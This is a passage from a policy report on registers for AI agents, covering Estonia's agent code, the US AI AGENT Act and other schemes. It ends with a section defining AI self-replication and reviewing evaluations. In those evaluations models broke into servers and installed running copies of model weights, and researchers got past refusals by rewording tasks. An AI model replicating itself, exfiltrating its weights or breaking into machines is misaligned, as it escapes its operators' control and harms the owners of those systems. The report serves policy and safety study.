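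It would be much worse if the thief stole the company's own signing key, which certifies the instances. The thief could then create any number of agents that looked genuine. The company would have to revoke the key and issue a new one, and in the meantime every honest customer's agent would stop working. The rules should therefore be strictest about how companies store these keys.

In both cases the register leads only to the victim of the theft. Catching the thief still takes ordinary detective work.

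### Directories that engineers have built

Several technical registries for agents exist already. Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, compared five of them.

| System | What it lists | How a reader can check an entry's source |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Servers that connect agents to tools and data | The publisher logged in through GitHub and, for some names, proved control of a web domain |
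| A2A Agent Cards | One agent's skills and login methods, in a file at a standard web address | The website's security certificate |
| AGNTCY Agent Directory Service | Agents' skills, requirements and costs | A digital signature, and an address that changes if the content does |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Agents inside an organisation | The organisation's own accounts and access rules |
| NANDA Index | Claims about what an agent can do | Signed statements that others can verify |

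Engineers designed most existing agent registries to help software find suitable agents and connect to them safely. A claimant in court needs to know the legal identity of the party behind an agent. Control of a web domain shows that the same party published two entries, but that party may be an anonymous person abroad. A government could reuse the registries' formats and signatures and add a check of legal identity, which would be far cheaper than building a new system.

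Hadfield and colleagues say that their scheme needs no new law or government body and could start with companies adopting existing standards. That seems right about the technology, but a company that expects complaints has little reason to join a voluntary scheme whose purpose is to direct complaints to it.

### What lawyers would add

*Visibility into AI Agents* proposes two measures in addition to identifiers. Companies would monitor agents as they act, so that they could stop clear violations, and keep activity logs for investigators. The three measures depend on each other. For example, an investigator with only an identifier knows whom to ask but may find no record of the event.

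*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) starts from agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. The law has long dealt with the problems that arise because an employer can't watch an employee all day. An earlier version (2025) points out that AI agents could be easier to supervise than people in one way, because their makers can design them to record everything they do. But agents act too fast and on too large a scale for ordinary monitoring, so somebody would need software to read the records. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proposals Kolt surveys include identifiers comparable to business registrations.

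*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) takes that comparison with companies furthest, proposing three tiers of registration. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration also records details such as the agent's function, its responsible deployer and the data it may use, and offers legal protection in return, including limited liability. Full registration also requires the deployer to post a bond to cover claims and accept a procedure for settling disputes. Werbach expects the protection to attract registrants without a government mandate, and insurers to use the records to price the risk.

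The incentive is clever, but it may leave victims without full compensation. If a deployer's liability is capped at a bond of €50,000 and its agent causes €2 million of damage, the victims lose €1.95 million. As a safeguard, Werbach suggests that courts could set the cap aside when a deployer abuses it, as they sometimes do with companies. But victims would have to go to court first, and an honest deployer with a small bond might not have abused the cap. A government that likes this model should set the bond according to the harm an agent could do, or offer some other reward for registering.

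Blycha and colleagues want to prevent unauthorised acts by agents rather than compensate for them afterwards. In the system they promote, each party's software would check every significant act against the agent's registered authority and block it if it didn't match. They list empirical validation among their open questions, so it is too early to base a law on this system.

### Harmful agents will not register

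A fraudster has no reason to register, and some agents may have nobody to register them. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, calls agents "untethered" when nobody can usefully trace their actions to an accountable person or institution. Some people release such agents on purpose, and others might leave one running when they die or disappear. Broughel, in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, adds that an agent's owner could be only a shell company, and notes that thousands of hobbyists already run open-source bots on their own machines.

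A register of AI agents can be useful even if criminals avoid it. Number plates help trace cars after ordinary accidents, even though bank robbers use false ones. Similarly, plenty of harm from agents will come from careless companies that are easy to identify and would probably register.

A stronger reply is that businesses could refuse to deal with unregistered agents. An agent can't rent a server, open an account or buy data unless another party agrees to deal with it. Blycha and colleagues argue that each business that joins leaves unregistered agents with fewer options. Hadfield proposes a similar rule for AI models, under which commercial buyers would be liable for failing to check registration, as employers are for failing to check whether someone may legally work. Some businesses have their own reasons to check, such as preventing fraud. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes a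 man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it through fake accounts.

Requiring businesses to refuse unregistered agents does not stop an agent that breaks in, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026. An agent can also use a website through an ordinary browser and pass for a person. The rule therefore looks most useful where businesses already check identity or could easily start, such as in banking, renting large amounts of computing power and ordering biological materials.

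### What refusal would cost

To refuse unregistered agents, a website has to distinguish agents from people. Picture puzzles do this badly and become less reliable as AI improves. The alternative is to ask everyone to prove they are human, which would put much of the burden on people who have never used an agent. The website also has to distinguish agents from ordinary software. More than half of internet traffic is now non-human, according to Cloudflare figures that Hadfield and colleagues report, and much of it presumably comes from search engines and other programs that have no agent ID and don't need one.

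People who run their own agents would suffer more. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that they might have to switch to large approved providers, which could keep excessive logs or serve them badly, for instance if they speak a less common language. Anonymous users could lose access altogether, including those with good reason to stay out of any register, such as an employee who uses an agent to send evidence of fraud to a journalist.

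One remedy is free, automatic registration. Both *Visibility into AI Agents* and *IDs for AI Systems* point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation that made security certificates free for websites. Free registration would help people with little money, but it wouldn't resolve the conflict between anonymity and accountability. Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web domain. If an agent register checked as little, a fraudster could join as easily as a hobbyist, and if it checked legal identity, the anonymous employee would still be excluded.

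Narrower rules come closer to solving this problem. A bank could require that agents making large transfers be linked to a verified person, while a news site could require nothing. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends that services generally admit agents without IDs and, if necessary, limit how fast they can act. An airline might allow an unregistered agent ten searches an hour and a registered one a thousand. The lower limit would inconvenience a hobbyist, but it would hinder someone trying to flood the site much more. Another option, in *Visibility into AI Agents*, is to let unregistered agents keep their access but consider registration when deciding who is liable for harm.

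### Surveillance

If agents handle people's shopping, banking and correspondence, records about agents are in effect records about people. *IDs for AI Systems* compares persistent IDs to the cookies that track users across websites, and warns that governments could force companies to disclose who is behind an agent. Advertisers or political campaigns could also try to influence a particular person's agent.

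The privacy risk of a register depends mostly on whether it lists individual instances or products. A central database of instances and their users would be a new and very attractive target for hackers and officials. A product register would add much less risk, because it need not contain users and the companies running the agents already have the sensitive records. But a legal duty to log activity would require even companies that would prefer to delete those records to keep them. The retention period should therefore be short for trivial tasks and longer for payments. Officials should also need a court order to connect an instance with a person.

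### False assurance

People may assume that a registered agent is safe. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without carrying out any checks. A 2009 study found that websites it had certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A plausible explanation is that businesses benefit most from a seal of approval when customers would otherwise distrust them. Operators of dishonest agents would have the same motive to register, particularly if registration were cheap.

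Supporters can answer that company registers have this problem too, and few people think that a company is honest merely because it is registered. The comparison holds only if the registrar claims equally little about agents. It could state on the public page that it has confirmed who runs the agent but has not tested the agent. The law could forbid companies to advertise registration as official approval. If an entry also includes test results, it should list the tester, the date and the version, and the registrar should check a random sample of these results each year. TRUSTe failed by claiming to have made checks that it often hadn't made, and a registrar that claims less is less likely to fail in the same way.

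## Agent registers proposed and under construction

Estonia hopes to become the first country with an official register of AI agents, and a bill in the US Senate would create one at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Neither register exists yet. Several governments already keep lists of AI companies or products, but an agent appears on them only if it belongs to another category the law covers.

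### Estonia's plan for an agent code

In June 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal announced that Estonia would create official digital identities for AI agents. ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* reports that his advisory board on AI had agreed to the idea the week before. The Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* describes a system in which AI could act for people, companies or organisations within clear limits, and others could verify and audit what it did. ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs* notes that the announcement did not say who would be liable or when the system would start.

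In *Built for Delegation* (2026), Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, sees Estonia's plan as a modest extension of a system that Estonians use every day. Some newspapers reported that the country was about to give bots legal rights, and Ilves argues that nearly all of this coverage missed the point. The essay gives his own views, not government policy, but explains the design more clearly than the announcement did.

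Every Estonian resident has an eleven-digit personal code. State registries, banks, pharmacies and schools all file their records under it, so their systems can easily match records about the same person. The code isn't secret and appears on invoices and class lists. Logging in or signing a document also takes a credential, such as an ID card and its PIN, so a thief can't do either with the code alone. Estonians log in with these credentials nearly 500 million times a year, or about once a day for each of the country's 1.4 million people.

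The same system records who may act for whom. An accountant files a company's taxes under her own login, using rights the company has granted her, and a parent can see a child's prescriptions. Ilves counts more than 190 separate permissions for tax and customs reporting alone. Each grant links two codes and specifies what the second person may do for the first, and until when. An AI agent has no code, so to file someone's taxes today it has to use that person's login, and the tax office sees only the person.

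Under the design Ilves described in August, a person could request a second code for use by machines. It would have the same format as a personal code but start with a 9, and the state would keep it in a separate register, linked to its owner. The first digit of an ordinary code shows a person's sex and century of birth, and the digits 1 to 8 cover everyone born before 2200, so 9 is free. Existing systems store grants as pairs of codes, so they could probably record a grant to an agent without much rebuilding.

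Suppose a translator wants an agent to prepare her tax return. She registers a machine code for the agent and allows it to read her income records and fill in the form until the end of March, but not to submit it. When the agent connects, the tax office's system detects a code starting with 9 and looks up its permissions. If the agent tries to submit the return, the system blocks it, and the translator has to submit the return herself with her ID card. In June, the government stressed that people could automate work this way without giving an agent access to all their data, according to Euronews' *Estonia creates AI 'ID codes' to govern autonomous agents* (2026).

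Ilves calls the code in this design a "digital twin" of the owner, which one agent or many could use, so it doesn't identify any particular agent. He cites Taavi Kotka, who once held the same government post, as saying that someone might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions on a single day and needs just one separate identity for all of them. This avoids the question of what counts as one agent. But, as when agents share a key, the tax office can't tell the translator's agents apart or stop just one of them.

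### The objections and the cabinet's approval

The government allowed 12 days for comments on the draft law, according to Delovye Vedomosti (2026), a Russian-language business newspaper in Estonia. Practitioners, state bodies and lawyers criticised it.

The government also narrowed the plan, which at first would have let both individuals and companies register agents, and let one person register several. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that only individuals will now be able to register, with one agent each, and that the government will see how this works before going further. A small trial is sensible for something no country has tried. But leaving out companies removes much of the practical value, because a business may file tax returns every month, while most people file once a year.

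The most damaging criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of comments, it described the draft as incomplete, contradictory and poorly prepared, warned that adopting it in its current form could be dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it. No ministry approved it by the deadline. The only government body that approved it was the State Chancellery, which supports the prime minister and cabinet.

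Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, said that registration alone wouldn't make an agent secure. The agent would also need a way to log in and sign that was about as strong as an ID card. If its security were weaker and people gave it broad powers, the whole system could become less secure than it is now. For example, an attacker could get into someone's tax account more easily through an agent with a weak key and full access than through the owner's ID card. Estonia's data protection regulator also asked what an entry in the register could prove, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system*.

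Liina Vahtras, the minister for economy and industry, replied that the codes would not give AI agents identities of their own but would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. This should reassure anyone who feared that Estonia was creating legal persons, although it is hard to reconcile with the prime minister's promise in June of "official digital identities for AI agents". It also doesn't answer Ansper's objection. A tax office can rely on the distinction only if it can verify that whoever presents the code is the owner's agent. Even then, an owner could give an agent their ordinary login, and the tax office would mistake the agent for the owner.

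Estonia's cabinet approved the bill on 12 November. According to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026), it would amend the Public Information Act and let people register an agent code. Delovye Vedomosti reports that the stated aim is to show whether a person or an agent took an action, and to ensure that agents' actions are safe, controllable and linked to a specific person. A code could achieve the first part for owners who choose to use it. The second depends on strong credentials and enforceable grants, and Cybernetica found the draft weak on both. Supporters have called the plan bold, while critics have called it a PR trick. The Riigikogu, the country's parliament, must still approve the bill before anyone can register a code.

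### What the AI AGENT Act would register

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, starts from the commercial problem that large platforms can block other companies' agents and promote their own, which might leave a shopper with an assistant that serves the shop's interests. The details below come from the June discussion draft, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the same main parts in the bill as introduced.

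The draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would give people the right to choose a "custodial user agent", which is software they have expressly authorised to deal with a large platform for them in a way that is "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable". A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, about one American in seven, in any month of the past year. The definition covers social media, shops, personal finance and AI services. These platforms would have to maintain an interface through which agents could do what the user could do, on the same terms. An Amazon customer, for example, could send her own agent to shop there. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) explains that if she used Amazon's assistant Alexa instead, it would have to put her interests before Amazon's.

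The register would list the providers of such agents. A provider would have to register with the FTC before any of its agents used a platform's interface, and the FTC could let providers self-certify to register. People who run an agent only for themselves also count as providers, so a hobbyist would have to register before using a home-made agent to check prices through Amazon's interface.

After a provider registers, the FTC or an independent certification body has 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft doesn't make clear whether the provider's agents may use platforms in the meantime. Allowing this could give a dishonest provider access to customers' accounts for six months before anyone examined the provider, but forbidding it could cause a start-up to run out of money while it waits. The FTC could settle this in its rules, perhaps by allowing new agents to search but not to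 pay.

Certification would create a presumption that the provider complies, but others could rebut this with evidence. A certification body would not be allowed to get most of its revenue from any single provider or platform. This test is rather weak, because a body with ten clients, each supplying a tenth of its income, would pass even though all its money came from companies that wanted a certificate.

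### Duties to the user and removal from the register

Registered agents would owe their users duties similar to those of a lawyer or financial adviser. An agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations. It would have to protect the user's data and could not use that data for advertising or profiling. It could not pass its authority to another company's agent unless the user had expressly agreed and the second agent owed the same duties. Users could not waive any of these protections.

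The AI AGENT Act would still let providers earn money from subscriptions, some advertising and possibly commissions on sales, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*. Suppose an agent earns a commission from one shop and none from another. If it buys a $100 toaster from the first when the second sells the same one for $90, it has plainly broken its duty. If the toasters differ slightly and cost the same, nobody may be able to tell whether the commission influenced its choice.

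Agents would also have to keep real-time records of what they did for a user and show them to the user on request. These records would help a customer whose agent booked the wrong flight, but would do less for a hotel with two hundred false bookings, because the draft gives businesses no equivalent right to see them and users can tell the agent to delete them. An investigator might therefore identify the provider from the register but find the records already deleted.

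The FTC could remove a provider from the register if the provider or one of its agents broke these duties. The draft is inconsistent about how many violations this takes. One clause seems to allow removal after a single violation by an agent, but another attributes agents' violations to the provider only if there is "a pattern or practice" of them, and the explanatory notes refer to repeat violations. This matters because removal would cut off all of the provider's customers at once.

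The FTC could also fine offenders, and would count each affected user as a separate violation. Its maximum penalty for breaking a rule of this kind was $53,088 per violation in 2025, so a breach that affected 1,000 users could in theory lead to fines of about $53 million, enough to matter to a large company.

### When a platform could refuse an agent

A platform could turn away an agent if its provider hadn't registered, if it had repeatedly helped with fraud or malicious activity, or if its user had withdrawn consent. The platform could also set privacy and security standards for agents, as long as it filed those standards with the FTC, which would publish them.

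If an agent failed those standards, the platform could refuse it but would have to give the provider its reasons and send the FTC a report. The provider would then have 14 days to fix the problem, though the draft puts that period in brackets as still open to change. The platform could keep the agent out until the provider showed that the agent met the standards. The provider could appeal to the FTC, which could restore access if the refusal was arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence. Platforms could also charge reasonable fees to agents that made too many requests, for example by checking one price thousands of times an hour.

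These rules balance the two sides' interests reasonably well, but they apply only to agents that use the special interface. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't deal with an agent that controls the user's browser and appears to the platform as the user. An agent that the FTC had removed from the register might switch to working through the user's browser.

The bill also leaves out most of the agents this report has discussed. It doesn't cover an agent that a company uses for its own business, or one that deals only with a small hotel's website. OpenAI's agents in July would not have been in the register either, because no consumer had authorised them to act.

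The draft bill also does not settle who pays for mistakes. If someone tells an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and it chooses a far more expensive one than they expected, the loss could fall on the user, the provider, the platform or the hotel. The bill asks a group of federal agencies to develop proposals on fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes. Until Congress or the agencies acted on those proposals, victims would have to rely on existing law.

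### Does the technology exist?

Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, argues that publishing the bill as a discussion draft was a tacit admission that nobody can yet govern agents in the way it requires. In her view, reliable records of what an agent did and why are still missing, as are a switch that lets a user withdraw consent and privacy and security controls better than today's best. When several agents work together, investigators may also be unable to trace a bad result to the agent responsible.

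The criticism is stronger for some of the bill's requirements than for others. A provider can record that its agent opened a page, compared four toasters and paid for one, because each step passes through software that the provider controls. The draft requires records of the agent's actions and doesn't mention its reasons. The problem of withdrawing consent is also partly solved, because people can already cancel an app's access to an online account, although a cancellation can take time to reach everyone who needs to know.

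Loyalty is much harder to check. Enforcing it requires knowing why the agent chose one toaster over another, and an AI model's written explanation doesn't reliably show what produced the choice. Goodman notes that an honest mistake about what a user wanted may look just like favouritism. The FTC could test for favouritism by giving an agent thousands of similar shopping tasks and checking whether it chose shops that paid commission more often than price and quality could explain. The test would reveal a pattern, but it couldn't prove that the agent had shown favouritism in any one customer's case.

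Goodman doesn't think the gaps are fatal, because a law can push companies to develop the missing tools. To encourage this, the draft gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 180 days to identify or write standards for delegation, checking an agent's identity and registration, real-time revocation, and auditable records. That is fast for technical standards. The Act would take effect within a year of enactment, even if the standards weren't ready.

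She also worries that an FTC register that decides which companies' agents may reach the largest platforms would be open to political pressure, because the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Under the draft, appeals go to the FTC itself, which would do little to reassure a provider that suspected such pressure. As of December 2026, the bill is before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

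### Finding agents that nobody registered

Both the Estonian code and the FTC register depend on agents that identify themselves. The Stop Rogue AI Act addresses agents that do not, through security standards that would include ways to find agents already inside an organisation's network.

A security team can look for AI agents by listing every key and password that the organisation has issued to software, checking which programs contact AI companies' servers, and looking for accounts that work faster or for longer than a person could. Davis Wright Tremaine already advises companies to list their agents and the credentials and network access each one has. These methods will miss some agents. For example, an agent that uses an open-weight model running on the organisation's own machines doesn't need to contact an AI company's servers.

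Detection and registration would work better together, because a security team could use a list of registered agents to rule out the legitimate ones and concentrate on the rest. But the Stop Rogue AI Act would not create a public register.

### Registers of developers and products

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires AI developers to register with the state if they train the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The list will therefore be very short. The Paypers, a news site that covers payments, reported in November 2026 that registration had opened. The register will give officials a named company to contact and penalise when something goes wrong. Like any list of developers, it won't help identify an agent, and officials can already name the largest developers without it. Its value is mainly legal, because registered companies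 can't easily dispute that the Act's other duties apply to them.

The EU's database will contain far more entries. Under the AI Act, a company must register itself and any high-risk AI system it offers before putting the system on the market. High-risk uses include selecting job applicants, marking exams and deciding who can get a loan. An entry covers the provider's name and contact details, the system's purpose and whether it is still on sale. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems. Most of the database will be open to the public, but entries on policing, migration and border control will be in a restricted section.

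An agent will appear in this database only if its purpose is on the high-risk list. An agent that screens job applications will need an entry, but one that books flights or manages a person's email will not, regardless of how much damage it could do with a stolen card. A general-purpose agent doesn't fit this system well, because its user may have it sort invoices and then rank job candidates on the same day. Because the high-risk rules were delayed, the duty to register won't start until December 2027.

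China has the longest experience with compulsory registration. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of starting the service. They must describe the algorithm, submit a self-assessment and display their filing number to users. In August 2023 China extended the system to generative AI services for the public and added a security assessment. A company offering an agent to the Chinese public would normally have to go through this process, but a business building an agent only for its own staff would not.

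China's example shows that a government can set up a compulsory register of AI products within a year or two. But the filing number identifies only the service, not the customer whose agent made a false booking. The authorities mainly care about what the services tell the public, so they designed the filing process more to control content than to trace actions.

Singapore relies on voluntary guidance. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework that advises organisations to give each AI agent its own identity and link it to a responsible person or department. An organisation that does this creates a register of its own agents. A bank could use its register to find out which department's agent had changed a customer's address, but the customer could not consult it. This approach is cheap and quick to introduce, but it depends entirely on each organisation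 keeping its register up to date.

| Scheme | What is registered | Compulsory? | Who keeps the register | What registration permits | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's agent code | A code tied to one person, for use by that person's agent | No | The state | Acting openly as a person's agent | Cabinet approved the bill; parliament still has to |
| US AI AGENT Act | Providers of consumer agents | Yes, to use large platforms' interfaces | FTC | Access on the same terms as the user | In Senate committee |
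| US Stop Rogue AI Act | Nothing; standards help organisations to find agents | Voluntary for most | No public register | Nothing | Introduced in the House |
| New York's RAISE Act | The largest AI developers | Yes | State of New York | No special access; it fulfils a legal duty | Registration open; law applies from January 2027 |
| EU database | High-risk AI systems and their providers | Yes | European Commission | Sale or use in the EU, with the Act's other conditions | Duty postponed to December 2027 |
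| China's filing system | Algorithms and generative AI services that could influence the public | Yes | Cyberspace Administration of China | Offering the service to the public | In force since 2022 and 2023 |
| Singapore's guidance | An organisation's own agents | No | Each organisation | Whatever the organisation allows | Published January 2026 |

### Which of these are safety measures?

New York's register and the EU database come from laws about the dangers of AI, although the EU law also aims to protect people's rights. The Stop Rogue AI Act is about security. Singapore's guidance is meant to help businesses adopt agents without losing control of them. Estonia's code is mostly a convenience, though it will have some security benefits if the government fixes the problems Cybernetica found.

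The AI AGENT Act is primarily a competition and consumer-protection bill. Its official title begins "To promote competition and reduce consumer switching costs" (US Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). Warner's summary (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) says it will let start-ups compete with the biggest technology companies on equal terms. The bill also concerns safety. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) lists it under "Promoting Competition, Safety, and Consumer Trust", and the explanatory notes justify registration as protection against malicious apps, such as the quiz that collected Facebook users' data for the consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

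The compulsory safety registers list developers or high-risk products, while the two schemes designed specifically for agents have main purposes other than safety. Those purposes affect how the schemes would work. A competition law is meant to get as many agents as possible onto the platforms, so a platform that refuses a suspicious agent has to justify the refusal to the FTC. A safety regulator would probably put the burden of justification on the agent's provider, at least where the agent could move large sums of money.

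The competition bill has the advantage of rewarding registration, which a safety regulator should copy. Providers that registered would gain access to platforms with tens of millions of customers. The government could make that access conditional on keeping logs, protecting keys and answering complaints, which would give providers a commercial reason to comply.

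## What counts as self-replication and how well AI systems can do it

Someone has to apply for an entry in a register, and there might be no one to do so for a copy that an AI system has made of itself. How likely such copies are depends partly on what counts as self-replication. Researchers have used the term for everything from duplicating a file to spreading through a chain of hacked servers, so their success rates mean little unless the reader knows what each team counted.

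### The elements of a definition

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai give one of the most careful definitions of self-replication. They say an AI system self-replicates when it "autonomously creates a running, separated copy of itself" with the same functionality, on a device it has access to. "Autonomously" means the system plans and carries out the steps itself. "Running" excludes a file that is only stored on a disk. "Separated" means the copy keeps working after someone switches off the original. The copy needs the same functionality because a weaker system might not be able to copy itself in turn.

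A full copy includes both the weights and the harness, since neither works as an agent without the other. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation Palisade Research, adds the instructions that the original was following. With these, a copy can carry on the original's work, including making more copies, without waiting for someone to give it a task.

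The copy should also be on another machine, though not everyone requires this. A second copy on the same computer adds little danger, because unplugging the computer stops both. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) ranks copying from level 0, duplicating a file in the same folder, to level 5, managing copies across many systems. Reaching a remote machine is level 3.

Pan and colleagues' definition doesn't mention permission, so an agent that moved itself to a faster server on its owner's instructions would meet it. Permission includes both approval to make the copy and approval to run it on a particular machine. A developer can approve a copy of its own model, but not the use of someone else's server.

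An AI system self-replicates if it sets up its own weights and harness on another machine, without a person carrying out the steps, and the copy can run independently of the original. The replication is unauthorised if the people entitled to approve the copy and the use of the machine haven't done so. Some researchers also ask whether the copy can survive a restart or an attempt to remove it. That affects how dangerous the copy is, but not whether the system has replicated itself.

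### Self-improvement and computer worms

An AI system self-replicates when it makes copies of itself, which is different from improving its own abilities. An agent could make a thousand copies that are no better than the original, or train a better version of itself without leaving its server. People often confuse the two, perhaps because the scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wanted to forbid both without human approval.

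A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself between machines without human help. Worms are much older than today's AI models and don't need one. They follow methods written in advance, so a worm usually fails on a device its author didn't expect. Zhou and Freeman (2026) point out in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that an AI system could work out how to use an unfamiliar device. But it has to move or download a file of many gigabytes, while an ordinary worm can be tiny.

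Some programs are both worms and self-replicating AI systems. Researchers in Canada and Britain have built a prototype virus that uses an AI model to break into computers and then runs the model on those computers' graphics processors (GPUs). Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes it as self-sustaining because the infected machines supply the computing power for the next attack. Air and colleagues mention an earlier worm that consisted only of text and spread by getting AI applications to pass it on, without copying any model.

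### Five hard cases

**A cloud service adds instances under load.** When a shopping website gets busy, ordinary software may start five more copies of its chatbot. This isn't self-replication, because the chatbot didn't start the copies. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does count it as self-replication when the operator puts an agent in charge of its own service and the agent starts the copies. That seems right if the copies run on other machines. The copying is also authorised, up to the number of copies the operator allowed.

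**An agent starts sub-agents.** A sub-agent is normally another session with the same model on the same servers. The agent doesn't copy its weights, and the sub-agent stops when the developer shuts the model down. An agent could start a thousand sub-agents this way without replicating. It would replicate if it installed its weights and harness on a new machine to run the sub-agents.

**An agent makes a backup.** A backup may contain the weights, harness and instructions, but it isn't running, and the agent completes the replication only when it starts the copy. If an agent saves its weights to another company's storage without permission, researchers call that exfiltration, which is serious even if the copy never runs.

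**An agent that installs a different model** isn't self-replicating under Pan and colleagues' definition, because the new model may be unable to continue the process. The Beijing statement covered both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability. This broader version makes sense for safety, since an agent could spread a capable open-weight model instead of itself. But it could also cover an engineer's AI assistant that installs a chatbot on request, so any legal rule based on it would have to depend more on whether the agent had permission.

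**A program copies itself but calls a model over the internet.** Only the harness is copied, so all the copies depend on one provider, which can stop them by closing an account if it notices them. Pan and colleagues mainly tested open models because a "copy" of a closed model's agent would stop working when the developer switched off the model.

### Tests that tell a system to copy itself

The Fudan study tested 32 models ten times each in the same harness. The researchers told each system to replicate itself into a container, an isolated software environment that behaves like a separate computer, and gave it the login details needed to obtain a container. The system had to transfer its files, find and install missing software, and start both the model and the agent program. An attempt succeeded if the copy was running and answered a greeting.

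Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The best two, based on Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, succeeded in seven of ten attempts. Even a model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, so a 70% score is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 40% to 89%. A system that scored zero may still be capable of succeeding, because one with a true rate of 20% would fail all ten attempts about one time in nine.

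OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their models could complete only some of the component tasks. Pan and colleagues suspect that those tests didn't bring out the models' full ability, and they published their own harness so that others could check. Their result is convincing evidence that by early 2025 an AI system could copy itself when given instructions and access to a machine. It doesn't show whether a system could get that access by itself.

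The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested more of the process, but tested each part separately. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides replication into obtaining money and computing power, getting the model's weights out, installing them elsewhere and keeping the copy running. It contains 86 tasks in 20 families. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first tests, scored above 50% on 15 families, and above 50% on the hardest variants in nine.

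Those scores measure the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so they can be much higher than the success rate on a single attempt. A model that succeeds 7% of the time would score about 52%. Every model failed the identity check, which required a fake ID card and a matching selfie. The tests could also underestimate ability, because AISI's *RepliBench* announcement describes models that noticed they were in a simulation and refused, or skipped steps that seemed unethical.

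AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, followed 11 of the 20 families over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. Models did better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves and keeping access. These success rates are for separate tasks, so they don't give the chance that a model could complete the whole process of replication. For example, a system with an independent 60% chance at each of four required stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI thought that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

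Scores can also reflect the limits of a test. In SOCK, eight models passed 26 of 40 model-task combinations. None got above level 2 for copying, but the suite had no task above that level, so the result doesn't show that the models couldn't go further.

### Palisade's results of May 2026

Air and colleagues tested the break-in and the copying together. They gave an agent the address of a server with a planted weakness and told it to break in and install a copy of a model there. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The table leaves out attempts in which the model refused.

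| Model | Attempts | Took full control of the server | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the rise from 6% to 81% took nine months, and it is far too large to be chance. The table shows that the improvement came in the later steps. Opus 4 already took control of the server every time, but it usually failed to move the weights or get the copy running. OpenAI's models also improved: GPT-5 succeeded in 0 of 47 attempts and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36.

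However, the Claude and GPT results don't meet the definition of self-replication above, because those agents installed a different model instead of copying themselves. Their own weights are on their developers' computers, so the researchers put the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model, on the starting machine and had the agents install those. To copy itself, Opus 4.6 would first have to steal its own weights from Anthropic, which the experiment didn't test. The Qwen models did copy their own weights, so their results, though lower, are better evidence of self-replication.

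Leaving out refusals also raises the success rates. If every attempt is counted, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 40 (73%), GPT-5.4 in 12 of 82 (15%) and Qwen3.5-122B in 9 of 124 (7%). The higher rates, without refusals, are more relevant to deliberate misuse, because the Qwen models refused inconsistently and the researchers could get around the refusals by describing the task differently.

The team then tested whether a copy could make another copy. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of attempts at the second step and 6% at the third, against new servers with different weaknesses. The researchers started each of these steps from a saved copy that had already succeeded. Multiplying the three rates suggests that three successful steps in a row would happen about once in a thousand attempts.

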